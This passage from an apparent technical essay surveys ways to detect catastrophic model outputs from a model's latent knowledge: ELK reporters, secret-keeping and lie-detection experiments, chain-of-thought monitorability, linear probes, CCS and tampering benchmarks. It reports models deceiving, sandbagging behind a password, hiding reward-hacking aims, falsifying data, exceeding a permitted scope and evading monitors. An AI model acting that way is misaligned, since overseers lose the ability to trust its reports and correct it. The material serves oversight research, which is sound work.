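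The standard also depends on the observer. An overseer has to know whatever the observer knows, so a debate that Alice judges may satisfy Alice but not someone who knows things she doesn't. Christiano regards this as a flaw in his definition. He expects a better definition to use justified belief, but he notes that philosophers have long worked on similar problems without making enough progress for his purposes.

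Even so, the overseer standard is the best fit for a catastrophe detector. It catches the indifferent M and the lying M, and if it covers the training process, it also catches Hubinger's table. It replaces the question of what M believes with whether an overseer has missed anything, which is closer to what the developers need to know. Its practical weakness is that a builder who needs a detector today has to work with M's answers or activations, and either can miss knowledge that the standard would require the overseer to have.

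### Harm that M does not foresee

For readings that rely on M's own expectations, there are four possible cases.

| | M expects large-scale harm | M does not expect large-scale harm |
|---|---|---|
| **The harm would be real** | C = 1. M proposes a refrigerant that it correctly expects to destroy the ozone layer. | C = 0. M proposes the same refrigerant without knowing what it will do. |
| **The harm would not be real** | C = 1. M proposes a harmless refrigerant that it wrongly expects to destroy the ozone layer. | C = 0. M proposes a harmless refrigerant and expects no harm. |

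The top right-hand case is an accident, as happened with chlorofluorocarbons. Chemists introduced them around 1930 as a safe replacement for poisonous refrigerants, and scientists recognised the danger to the ozone layer only in the 1970s, so a detector based on what the inventors knew would have returned 0.

ARC defines a catastrophe by what happens in the world, so a large enough accident counts even if M did not predict it. A knowledge-relative detector used alone would miss such accidents and so underestimate the total risk. Adding an outside detector, and counting an output as catastrophic if either detector returns 1, would catch some of them. If the outside detector flags three outputs in a million and the knowledge-relative one flags two, the combined rate is between three and five in a million, depending on how many outputs both flag. The combination would still miss accidents that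 neither M nor the outside detector could predict, and it would include the false alarms of both detectors.

The output in the bottom left-hand case would do no harm, but an M that proposes a compound because it expects the compound to destroy the ozone layer is still dangerous, since it might get the chemistry right next time. C should count this output if the estimate is meant to help find deceptive alignment, but not if it is meant to forecast physical damage.

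False beliefs matter most when M thinks it is in a simulation. Suppose testers ask M to shut down a simulated electricity grid, but a configuration mistake connects M to a real one. M shuts down the real grid and millions of people lose power. If M was sure that the grid was simulated, its own information did not imply any harm, so C returns 0.

The verdict is less clear if M had reason to suspect that the grid was real. M might have seen live customer records that no test would contain and never considered what they meant. A detector that looks for beliefs in M's plan would return 0, while one that checks what follows from M's information might return 1. Or M might have thought there was a 5 percent chance that the grid was real and gone ahead with the shutdown. If shutting down a real grid would certainly cause large-scale harm, q is 5 percent, so C returns 1 with τ at 1 percent and 0 with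 τ at 10 percent.

A deceptive M could also claim that it had taken the grid for a simulation, so its word should not be enough to excuse it. And if developers excuse sincere mistakes, training could favour models that readily conclude they are in a simulation. Developers therefore have a reason to set τ low for outputs that would be disastrous outside a simulation.

M may also be unable to foresee its own behaviour. Suppose it proposes to run the refrigerant factory, and its weights would lead it to sabotage the factory if it ever saw the factors of RSA-2048. M may have no belief about what it would do then, so an overseer that knew everything M knew when it made the proposal might not foresee the sabotage either. The overseer would have to study how M would respond to inputs that nobody has yet produced.

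### When retraining changes the definition

Because M is one of the inputs to C, retraining can change the score even when M's behaviour stays the same. Suppose M always proposes the same refrigerant. If retraining teaches it atmospheric chemistry, C may begin to return 1. If M then loses that knowledge, C goes back to 0, even though the refrigerant is just as dangerous to the ozone layer.

This is a serious problem if developers train M to reduce the estimate. They want M to stop proposing harmful compounds, but M could instead forget the chemistry or stop drawing the conclusion. Where C relies on a readout, M could also keep the knowledge in a form that the readout doesn't recognise. Any of these three changes would lower the estimate but leave the proposals as dangerous as before.

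Developers could partly separate these effects by keeping a copy of the model from before the retraining. They would estimate P(C(x, M_new(x), M_old) = 1), the probability that the detector flags the new model's output when it uses the old model's knowledge. Suppose the detector flagged 20 in a million of the old model's outputs using the old model's knowledge, and flags two in a million of the new model's outputs using the new model's knowledge. If it flags 19 in a million of the new outputs using the old model's knowledge, M has hardly improved and has probably lost or hidden what it knew. If it flags only two, the behaviour has probably changed.

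The comparison works for detectors that question a model about an output or read its activations while it examines one, but not for a detector that looks for beliefs in the plan behind the output, because the old model did not make that plan. The old model also cannot recognise a harm that only the new model has learned to cause, so the developers would need to run the new model's detector as well and flag an output if either detector gives a warning.

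## Asking the model whether its output is harmful

The simplest readout is to ask M. After M proposes the refrigerant, the builder asks it whether wide use of the compound would cause large-scale harm, and C returns 1 if M answers yes. The builder could also ask M for a probability and compare it with the threshold τ.

M may give a wrong answer even when it knows the right one. A deceptive M would lie. An M with no hidden aims could also answer wrongly, because language models learn to write what people would write, and a chemist who read the proposal would call the compound safe. Training M to answer truthfully is difficult for the same reason as in the vault example, since people can supply correct answers only for cases they understand. Christiano and colleagues based their 2021 argument about ELK on this difficulty.

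### The honest translator and the human simulator

Christiano and colleagues start by adding a second output to the model, called the reporter. The reporter has access to the calculations the model uses to predict what will happen, and it answers questions about them in plain language. People train it on cases where they are confident of the answer. In the vault, these might be cases where a weak AI runs the equipment and any tampering is obvious. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that the reporter would also answer harder questions honestly, since the model already understands the situation and only has to put it into words.

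To find out how the training could fail, ARC assumes that the model and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network whose links show which variables depend on which others. The model's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human's has a single variable for where the diamond is. An honest translator, which ARC calls the direct translator, works out the human's variable from the model's variables. It looks up which points contain diamond and reports whether they are inside the vault. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from seeing only the actions and the predicted footage. ARC describes learning to map between the two models of the world as the core difficulty of ELK.

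With refrigerants, the honest translator would use M's prediction of the chemistry, while the human simulator would use M's prediction of what chemists would conclude from the proposal. The builder could train a reporter on four familiar compounds, asking whether wide use of each would damage the ozone layer.

| Compound | M's prediction | Chemists' conclusion | Training label | Honest translator | Human simulator |
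|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | Damage | Damage | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CFC-12 | Damage | Damage | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Propane | No damage | No damage | No | No | No |
| Ammonia | No damage | No damage | No | No | No |
| M's new compound | Damage | No damage | None | Yes | No |

Both reporters get all four labelled cases right, so the training data don't favour either. They disagree only about the new compound, which has no label. If chemists labelled it, they would answer no. The human simulator would then match all five labels and the honest translator only four, so training would favour the simulator.

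An ordinary question-answering product could tolerate a few errors on obscure compounds, but a catastrophe detector has to get these cases right. The builder wanted to use M's knowledge to catch harms that people and outside detectors miss, and a human simulator misses the same ones. Suppose 20 in a million of M's proposals would destroy the ozone layer and chemists would recognise 15 of them. A detector based on the honest translator would fire 20 times, and one based on the human simulator would fire 15 times. Developers could then train M until either detector stopped firing, but with the human simulator, M could go on making the five harmful proposals that chemists miss.

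If M can discuss ozone damage fluently and correctly predicts that instruments would record it, but still answers no, then the new compound is the kind of undisputed case that Christiano and colleagues rely on.

### Attempts to favour the honest answer

In 2021 the group looked for a better training method by playing a game in which one side proposed a method and the other described a situation where that method would produce a bad reporter. The situation could be unlikely, as long as it was possible, because they wanted a method that would work however capable the model became and whatever it learned.

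The first strategy was to get better labels. A human operator could run the vault, try to fool human observers, and then label the cases truthfully. If the operator used a software flaw that the observers had not thought of, a reporter that simulated the observers would be wrong. But the reporter could simulate a more careful person who checked every known flaw. That reporter would match the operator's labels and still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

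AI assistants could help by doing science and teaching people what they found. But training a network to predict well may take much less computation than training one that can also explain its predictions. Christiano and colleagues give the example of protein folding, where a model that explains why a protein folds as it does could take far more computation to train than one that only predicts the shape. M could therefore stay ahead of any assistants that the developers had enough computation to train. A more speculative method would search directly for the changes to people's picture of the world that most improve their predictions. But the best picture might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", so people who adopted it could predict the footage without being able to say whether the diamond was there.

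The group then looked for a penalty that would make training prefer the honest translator when both reporters fit the data. They considered penalising complexity, because a simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning. But if M's picture of the world is large and strange enough, translating it could be more complex than imitating a person. Penalising slow reporters has a similar weakness, because imitating a person may be quick if the training questions are easy. They thought this objection less decisive and left open whether well-chosen questions could make the honest translator faster.

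Another penalty would favour reporters that use the early stages of M's calculation. The translator can answer as soon as M has computed that a robber takes the diamond, whereas the simulator seems to need the finished footage. However, a robber might first rig the camera so well that nobody could ever notice the theft. A bad reporter could then predict that people would still believe the diamond was safe, and answer before M had computed whether the robber took it.

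A translator also works only with the model it was made for, while a simulator works with any model that predicts the same footage. Training could penalise reporters that work with many models, but a simulator could avoid the penalty by checking which model it was attached to and giving nonsense answers if it was a different one. Training could also penalise inconsistent answers to related questions. A bad reporter might then learn to answer consistently, although the group was far from certain that it could always do so with little computation.

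Later, ARC's *ELK prize results* discussed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more or respond more to changes in M's internal state. A simulator could use that state as a source of randomness to choose among accounts of events that a person would find consistent with the footage. Its answers would then vary with M's state without being more truthful.

The counterexamples show that none of these methods can guarantee an honest reporter, but not that training usually produces a human simulator. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 percent. Finding out whether models answer honestly in practice requires experiments on models that are known to be hiding something.

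### Models that keep secrets

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a fact while denying that they knew it. They taught versions of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, to hint at a secret word such as "gold" but never write it. Other versions gave advice suited to a user of one gender while denying that they knew the user's gender. Llama 3.3 70B, a larger open model from Meta, learned to follow instructions encoded as strings of letters and digits without revealing what the instructions were.

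The researchers knew the secrets because they had trained them into the models, but they also checked that the models used them. For example, they gave the gender model two-choice questions whose correct answer depended on the user's gender. In all three cases, the trained models scored far above the original models, and about as well as the original models did when the prompt contained the secret.

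A smaller language model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secret. As a baseline, the auditor saw only a question and the model's reply. A refusal contained no information about the secret, so an auditor guessing the user's gender from one would be right about half the time. In one of the most effective methods, the researchers began the model's reply with "My secret is:" and the model finished the sentence. In another, they had the model write the user's side of the conversation, since its training in secrecy might apply only when it was playing the assistant. With these methods, the auditor succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on gender and on the encoded instructions. The secret word was harder to guess because training had strongly suppressed that one English word, but asking for it in another language helped.

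A builder could do the same with the refrigerant by starting M's answer with "The most serious harm this compound would cause is". But a model that knew of no harm would also have to finish the sentence, and it might invent one. The auditor in the experiment had been told what kind of secret to look for, and there was always one to find. A builder judging millions of outputs wouldn't know whether M was hiding something or what it might be.

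The secrets were also easy to put into words. Cywiński and colleagues note that a person might have uncovered them through a longer conversation, and that a model might store a secret in a more scattered form if it arose naturally during longer training. The experiments therefore test whether a model can be made to reveal a fact it is withholding but could easily state, not whether it can translate knowledge that has no obvious human description.

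### Training models to be honest

At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of methods in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*. They used five situations in which a Claude model gives false answers. They did not let any method learn from correct answers in those situations, because a developer would not have them in the cases that matter. The table gives the evidence that the model knew its answers were false and shows how well the best methods performed.

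| Situation | Model | Evidence that the model knew better | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user implies a harmful purpose, and the model picks the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | It answers correctly when the question is neutral | Near or above 80% honest |
| A role in the prompt pressures the model to lie | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | It answers correctly without the pressure | Near or above 80% honest |
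| The model follows an instruction written in cipher and denies it | Claude Sonnet 3.7, specially trained | It obeys new instructions in the same cipher | Near or above 80% honest |
| The model does badly at mathematics unless the prompt contains a password | Claude Sonnet 3.7, specially trained | It gets the answers right with the password | 58% of the performance with the password |
| The model hides its aim of exploiting flaws in the system that scores it | Claude Haiku 3.5, specially trained | It reveals the aim under some indirect questioning | 36% honest after training, against 10% with prompting |

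On average, the models were honest 27 percent of the time before any intervention. Training them on unrelated conversations, in which the reply was honest even though the prompt encouraged deception, raised the rate to 52 percent. Adding an instruction to be honest raised it to 65 percent. Training on ordinary text, code or instructions had a smaller effect, so the improvement did not come only from the models forgetting how they had learned to lie.

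The cipher is the most informative case for a catastrophe detector because someone who could not read it would not know what the model had been told to do. When asked after the honesty training, one model correctly reported that its instruction was to "treat each moment like high drama". A human simulator that imitated someone unable to read the cipher would not have given that answer, so this is some evidence that general honesty training can extend to facts the questioner does not know. However, people can break this simple cipher, and the decoded instruction is ordinary English, so M's knowledge of an unfamiliar harm could be much harder to bring out.

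Wang and colleagues also asked models to judge whether quoted replies contained falsehoods. They measured success by the chance that a randomly chosen lie would score higher than a randomly chosen honest reply, which would be 0.5 for guessing. Simply asking the lying model to judge its own replies in a separate conversation gave 0.82, and the best honesty training and prompting raised this to 0.88. But the researchers had not trained the models to defend their lies in every setting, and a deceptive M might do so.

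Even 0.88 is far from what a tail-risk estimate would need. On ordinary user requests, most of the lie detectors flagged about 5 percent of Claude's replies, some of them with good reason. At that rate, false alarms would far outnumber any rare catastrophic outputs, as they could with an outside detector. Asking about large-scale harm would presumably produce fewer false alarms than asking about any falsehood, but it would have to produce thousands of times fewer. Indirect questioning also produced many false alarms. When the researchers had the mathematics model continue the conversation as the user, the continuation indicated an error for 77 percent of the wrong solutions and 40 percent of the correct ones.

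Models in experiments of this kind may not be lying at all. A model trained to call the sky green may have come to believe it, or may produce the words by reflex. A lie detector tested on such a model may fail because there is no lie to detect, or appear to succeed by detecting something else. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving surveyed seven families of openly available trained models and found, for most families, only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. They therefore built 13 reasoning models and verified their hidden beliefs. Claude's multiple-choice answers are less open to this objection, since the same model answers correctly when nobody mentions a harmful purpose. The hidden aim of Claude Haiku is less certain, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

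*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), the source of the test in which a role pressures the model to lie, found that larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest. M can also conceal a harm without lying about it. Anthropic notes that a lie detector scores only what a model asserts, so M could describe the refrigerant's cooling power accurately and leave out its damage to the ozone layer. Detecting catastrophic outputs therefore requires asking about harm directly instead of checking whether the proposal is true.

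If developers train M on the verdicts, they may also teach it to evade them. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), from the research group FAR.AI, found that training against a lie detector can produce either honesty or evasion. The training reduced deception when the detector caught a large share of lies, the model learned from responses it had not generated during training, and a strong penalty kept it close to its original behaviour. Developers who use the reporter only to measure risk avoid this pressure, at least until somebody uses the estimate to choose which version of M to keep.

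### What written reasoning adds

Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer. If M writes that the compound will release chlorine in the upper atmosphere, but that the user asked only about cooling, the builder has good evidence that M knew about the harm. The builder doesn't have to think of the right question to get this evidence. But M may still have known about the harm if its chain of thought doesn't mention ozone.

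Tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model as of September 2026, provide a real example of a model's reasoning revealing what it knows. UK AISI gave Astra simulated cybersecurity tasks in which it could attack systems outside the permitted scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in runs chosen because such attacks were likely, Astra always considered the scope in its reasoning but often violated it anyway. Anyone reading that reasoning would know that Astra had at least thought about the limits. Astra also often wrote that the environment might be simulated, and the testers could not tell how much this affected its behavior.

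In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, showing written reasoning to the lie detector raised its score only slightly, from 0.95 to 0.96 when a role pressured the model to lie, from 0.80 to 0.84 with the cipher, and from 0.64 to 0.66 with the password.

Reading the chain of thought may add less as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 3, 2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that another system is less able to tell from the available record, including the chain of thought, what Astra did and why. Astra tends to write shorter and less informative reasoning, and sometimes almost none. In one evaluation on health questions, testers changed the question in a way that shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that appeared independent of the change. Its final answers, however, acknowledged the change more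 often than Sol's did.

Astra can also shape its reasoning on request. OpenAI found that, in reasoning chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (word fragments), Astra followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5. When told to think about anything except a history question, Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then answered the question correctly. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the content of the reasoning in training, so it can't fix the problem simply by removing such pressure.

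Written reasoning is still useful despite this. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the steps it needed for a hard problem inside unrelated text, and most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which the model was told to evade. The company also judges Astra less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. But Astra can solve many more problems without writing anything down. If M could recognise the ozone damage without writing anything down, the lack of any mention in its written reasoning would be weak evidence that it didn't know.

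OpenAI names two possible supplements. One is monitoring a model's activations, and the other is confessions, in which a model gives a separate account of its own conduct. Wang and colleagues had already included two kinds of confession in their honesty training. Training on confessions about deceptive instructions was best at making models honest, and training on confessions about earlier lies was best at detecting lies. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra had falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. When asked follow-up questions, it sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction instead of confessing.

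### Signs that the answers follow human belief

A builder can't compare M's answers with the truth in the cases that matter most, but can look for patterns that a human simulator would produce, such as copied mistakes. The builder could have chemists judge 200 compounds from written summaries while a laboratory tests the same compounds and keeps the results. Suppose the chemists are wrong about 20 of them, and M correctly predicts the laboratory's measurements for all 20. If M's answers about harm still agree with the chemists on 18 of the 20, those answers are following what the chemists believe. If M had predicted the measurements wrongly, it might simply have made the same mistakes as the chemists.

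Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing two nearly identical situations, one where tampering is obvious and one where it is hidden. A builder could ask M about the same compound twice, once with a proposal that mentions the release of chlorine and once with one that leaves it out. If M already knows the compound's chemistry, its answer should be the same both times. If M reports harm only when the proposal mentions chlorine, it is probably reporting what a reader could notice.

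The earlier tests of what M predicts and chooses also help check its answer. If M calls the compound harmless but predicts or acts as if it were harmful, the answer leaves out information M uses elsewhere. This would not show whether M was lying or imitating a person.

Another test is to change who supplies the labels. The builder could train one reporter on labels from chemistry students and another on labels from atmospheric scientists, both attached to the same M. Two honest translators would give the same answers, because M's knowledge is the same. If the first reporter misses the harms that students usually miss and the second does not, at least the first is imitating the people who labeled its training data.

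All these tests need cases where someone knows the truth or can see a contradiction. A human simulator would pass them if it imitated the best-informed people involved and kept its answers consistent with whatever they could check. So passing all the tests rules out only simulators of people who know less than the testers, although failing one is strong evidence that the answers follow human belief.

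## Reading the model's assessment from its activations

A builder who can't trust M's answers can look for the forecast inside M. As M processes a request and writes a proposal, each layer of the network represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. If M has predicted that its refrigerant will destroy the ozone layer, those numbers should contain some trace of the prediction, even if M never states it. The usual tool for finding the trace is a probe.

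### How a linear probe works

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Let h be the activations at one layer and one token, w a list of weights of the same length, and b a constant. The probe computes a score

s = w · h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

and usually converts it to a number between 0 and 1 with p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The detector C returns 1 if p is above a threshold t.

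Suppose a layer had only three activations, h = (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe had w = (1.5, 0.5, −2) and b = −0.5. Then s = 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 1, and p is about 0.73. C would return 1 if t were 0.5, and 0 if t were 0.9. A real layer has thousands of activations per token, but M has already computed them, so running the probe takes very little extra computation.

To train the probe, the builder collects outputs whose consequences people know, such as proposals for a thousand familiar compounds, and labels each with ℓ = 1 for large-scale harm or ℓ = 0 for none. The builder then runs M on each output, records the activations, and adjusts w and b to minimize the average of −ℓ log p − (1 − ℓ) log(1 − p). This penalty is largest when the probe is confident and wrong. M's weights don't change. A simpler method, difference-in-means, sets w to the average activations for the harmful examples minus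 the average for the harmless ones.

A linear probe can only add up what M has already computed, so it is much less likely than a large classifier to do the chemistry itself. But p measures how closely M's activations resemble those for the harmful training examples, while q in the earlier definition of the detector was the probability of harm that follows from M's information. A p of 0.73 does not mean that M's information implies a 73 percent chance of ozone damage, so the builder has to choose t separately from τ.

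### Labels, layers, tokens and thresholds

The labels should record what M expects, but nobody can look that up. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, point out that there is no well-defined procedure for establishing what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or think it knows. In practice, the builder uses the real consequence as the label and hopes that M predicted it. If M wrongly predicts that a harmful compound is safe, the label pushes the probe away from M's prediction and towards some other feature of the compound, such as the chlorine in its name. The builder can reduce this problem by keeping only compounds for which M correctly predicts the laboratory measurements.

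With the encryption standard, the builder could create the labels by instructing M to calculate the numbers from a secret in half the cases and to choose them at random in the other half. These labels would be correct even though nobody could recover them from the numbers. However, M might represent a secret differently when it was instructed to use it than when it had decided to hide it.

The choice of layer also affects what the probe finds. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) found that middle layers worked best. Early layers contained little usable information, and probes on late layers sometimes followed the model's upcoming answer instead of the truth. The researchers measured each probe by its AUROC, here the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5.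 They chose the earliest layer whose margin above 0.5 was at least 95 percent of the best layer's margin. For example, if the best layer scored 0.90, they would use the first layer to reach at least 0.88.

The builder must also decide which tokens to read. The forecast might appear at only a few points in a long engineering plan, and averaging over the whole plan could hide it. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 14 percent of the requests in short prompts, but 99 percent of those buried in very long prompts of computer code. A probe that took weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and kept the highest one missed only 3 percent of the requests in long prompts. But taking the highest score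 in a long text also creates more chances for a false alarm. One design that picked out the highest-scoring tokens missed none of the requests in long prompts but flagged 82 percent of harmless long prompts.

Another option is to add a question about large-scale harm after the proposal and read the activations just before M answers. This gives an obvious position at which to apply the probe, but the question might cause M to work out a harm it had not considered while writing.

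A higher threshold t produces fewer false alarms and more missed harms. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. Their probe still flagged 0.7 percent of short, ordinary prompts. At that rate, it would flag 7,000 of every million harmless outputs. A detector for rare catastrophes would therefore need a much higher threshold, and its builder would have to check that it still caught any of them.

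### A search without labels

People can't label the cases that matter most, so some researchers have tried to find a model's knowledge without labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known attempt, contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

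CCS takes a yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It records the model's activations for both versions and subtracts the average for each answer, so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last. The probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to reduce

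(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The probe could satisfy this term alone by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the second term is lower when one of the probabilities is small. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for a bias towards one answer, were right 67.2 percent of the time, and a probe trained with correct labels was right 83.7 percent of the time. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. Most of the models were hardly affected, but one model's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. CCS was still right 83.8 percent of the time on that model, so it seemed to be finding something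 more stable than the model's answers.

Farquhar and colleagues then proved that a probe can get the best possible CCS score, zero, by tracking any feature that divides questions into two groups. The probe gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for the first group and the reverse for the second. The probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always zero, so the total score is zero. The feature could be whether the question mentions chlorine. It could also be whether a chemist would answer yes, since a chemist's beliefs can be just as consistent as the truth. The score therefore cannot be used to tell M's knowledge from the output of a human simulator.

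The proof shows that such probes exist but not that training would find them, so the researchers also ran experiments. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, and many of the probes predicted the random word perfectly. In another experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that these probes may have detected only whether Alice's word matched the answer at the end of the prompt. In a third experiment, Alice gave wrong answers whenever a text was about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers, although these probes differed from the others only in their random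 starting weights.

Later work such as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove distracting features before the search. That should work for distractions like the inserted word "banana", but representing what different groups of people believe helps a model predict internet text, and those beliefs are harder to remove without already knowing which features represent them and which represent the model's own assessment. Probes trained with correct labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. But correct labels require cases where people know the answer, so the builder still needs to find out whether a probe trained on those cases works on others.

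### Alice, Bob and the Python vault

Mallen and colleagues tested this by training 96 "quirky" models, each of which answered correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and made systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, so he thinks 26 + 33 = 69. In some other tasks, the prompt asks whether Bob thinks a city is the capital of a region. The model is then trained to report a mistaken person's belief, so this is close to a direct test for a human simulator.

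The researchers trained probes only on Alice's questions. In her prompts, the model's answer is always meant to match the truth, so a probe could learn to follow either. They then tested the probes on Bob's prompts where Alice and Bob would disagree. On these prompts, a probe that followed the truth would have an AUROC of 1, and one that followed Bob's answers would have an AUROC of 0.

In the middle layers, the probes mostly followed the truth. The best method recovered 89 percent of the gap between a probe that followed Bob and one that followed Alice. In the hardest test, the researchers trained the probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest ones. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.79, where following Bob would have given 0.53 and following Alice 0.87, so it recovered about three quarters of the gap. CCS, which can learn from examples without labels, recovered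 54 percent when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15 percent when trained on all the data.

These results are encouraging for the builder, who also has to train on easy compounds and apply the probe to hard ones. But the researchers taught the models Bob's mistakes through brief fine-tuning and asked about facts that people could check. Detecting that 26 + 33 = 69 is false is a different task from reading a model's forecast of what would happen if somebody carried out a plan.

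*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) came closer to that. It studied cases in which several measurements suggest success although the real outcome is failure. One of its four datasets recreates the diamond vault in short Python programs. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". A robber's code can replace the diamond with a hard rock, while other code overwrites the functions that measure shine and print the description. All three measurements are then positive even though the diamond is gone.

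Each dataset has trusted examples, where the measurements always match the truth, and untrusted ones, where they may not. The task is to distinguish real successes from fake ones using the measurements, without the true answers for the untrusted examples. The builder is in this situation if the training compounds are simple enough for the ozone tests to be reliable, but M's new compound might have been designed to pass them.

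A second dataset contains about 3,800 training stories in which an AI system describes its plan to earn a certain amount of money. Some of the systems instead plan to deceive the auditor who checks the account, for example with a forged bank website. GPT-4 labels what the auditor would find and whether the account would really contain the money. To succeed, a probe has to detect something about the plan's outcome, not just talk of crime, because the researchers included plans that make real profits through hacking, identity theft and forgery.

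Probes trained only on the trusted stories did worse than chance, tending to score fake successes above real ones. A probe trained on the true answers for the untrusted stories was almost perfect, so the activations did contain the information, and the probes trained on trusted stories had picked up something else. This is a serious warning for anyone who plans to train on familiar refrigerants and rely on the result.

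The most successful method on the stories trained a probe on examples where the measurements disagreed. If the bank's website shows the money but the bank says on the phone that the money isn't there, somebody may have tried to tamper with the evidence and only partly succeeded. The builder could similarly train a probe on compounds that pass two ozone tests and fail a third, without knowing the truth about any compound that passes all three. The method beat the simple alternatives but was far from perfect. It also needs examples of failed tampering, and a sufficiently careful M might not leave any. On a third dataset, where the task was to judge whether a program that passed its tests was correct, none of the methods did much better than the simplest ones, partly because the task was too difficult for the models.

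### Harmful requests and harmful consequences

Recent work has found that models represent something like harmfulness. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of three chat models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, on harmful and harmless instructions. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations mainly reflected whether the instruction was harmful, while at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it, they mainly reflected whether the model was going to refuse. Someone who built a harmfulness detector using the second position could end up with a refusal detector, which would be useless on a proposal that M had already agreed to write.

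To test whether the models use these representations, Zhao and colleagues gave them harmless instructions such as "how to kill the lights in my room" and asked whether the instructions could cause harm. The models normally answered "No". When the researchers added the difference-in-means direction for harmfulness to the activations, the answer tended to change to "Certainly". Adding the direction for refusal generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction therefore affects the models' judgement, which is better evidence that they use the representation than a high probe score alone.

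The researchers turned this into a detector called Latent Guard, using only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. When persuasive rewording had led a model to comply with harmful requests, Latent Guard identified 42 to 75 percent of those requests as harmful, depending on the model. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to recognise unsafe requests, identified between 0 and 18 percent. Latent Guard also correctly classified most of the harmless requests that the models had refused, so it does more than react to alarming words. Further training on up to 400 examples of compliance made the models accept harmful instructions but hardly changed the harmfulness signal.

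Latent Guard, though, classifies the request before the model starts its answer. A request for a cheap new refrigerant is harmless, and the danger comes from the compound that M chooses. People could also recognise the harmful requests in the tests, such as those for instructions for an attack. The experiments show that a model can represent "this person is asking for something harmful" without acting on it, but not that the same direction would respond to "this design will destroy the ozone layer in thirty years". Zhao and colleagues found that the direction differs between categories of risk, so a builder will probably need training examples for many kinds of harm, and these would not include a kind that only M has identified.

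Companies have begun to use probes in products for the same purpose. Google DeepMind's research informed the probes that now help to detect misuse in Gemini. The best probes performed about as well as a language model asked to judge each prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the 8 percent of prompts with uncertain probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced errors further. But Kramár and colleagues studied only user prompts, and cybersecurity experts selected and labelled the main set of attacks. The selected probe distinguished most attacks from harmless questions about security, such as how a past data breach had happened, so it was detecting the purpose of the request as well as its subject. When another model disguised the attacks as stories, the probe missed 42 percent of them, which suggests it also relied on wording.

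Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) is a little closer to what the builder needs because its probes read whole exchanges, including Claude's replies, to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The training labels came from an outside classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Sonnet 4, so the probe learned to predict that classifier's labels. If it predicted them perfectly, it would miss every harm that the labelling classifier missed. In practice, the probe's errors overlapped less with an external classifier's errors than two external classifiers' errors overlapped with each other. This makes the probe useful alongside an external classifier and suggests that the activations contain information that the external classifiers don't use, but it doesn't show that this information is a forecast of consequences.

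### Putting activations into words

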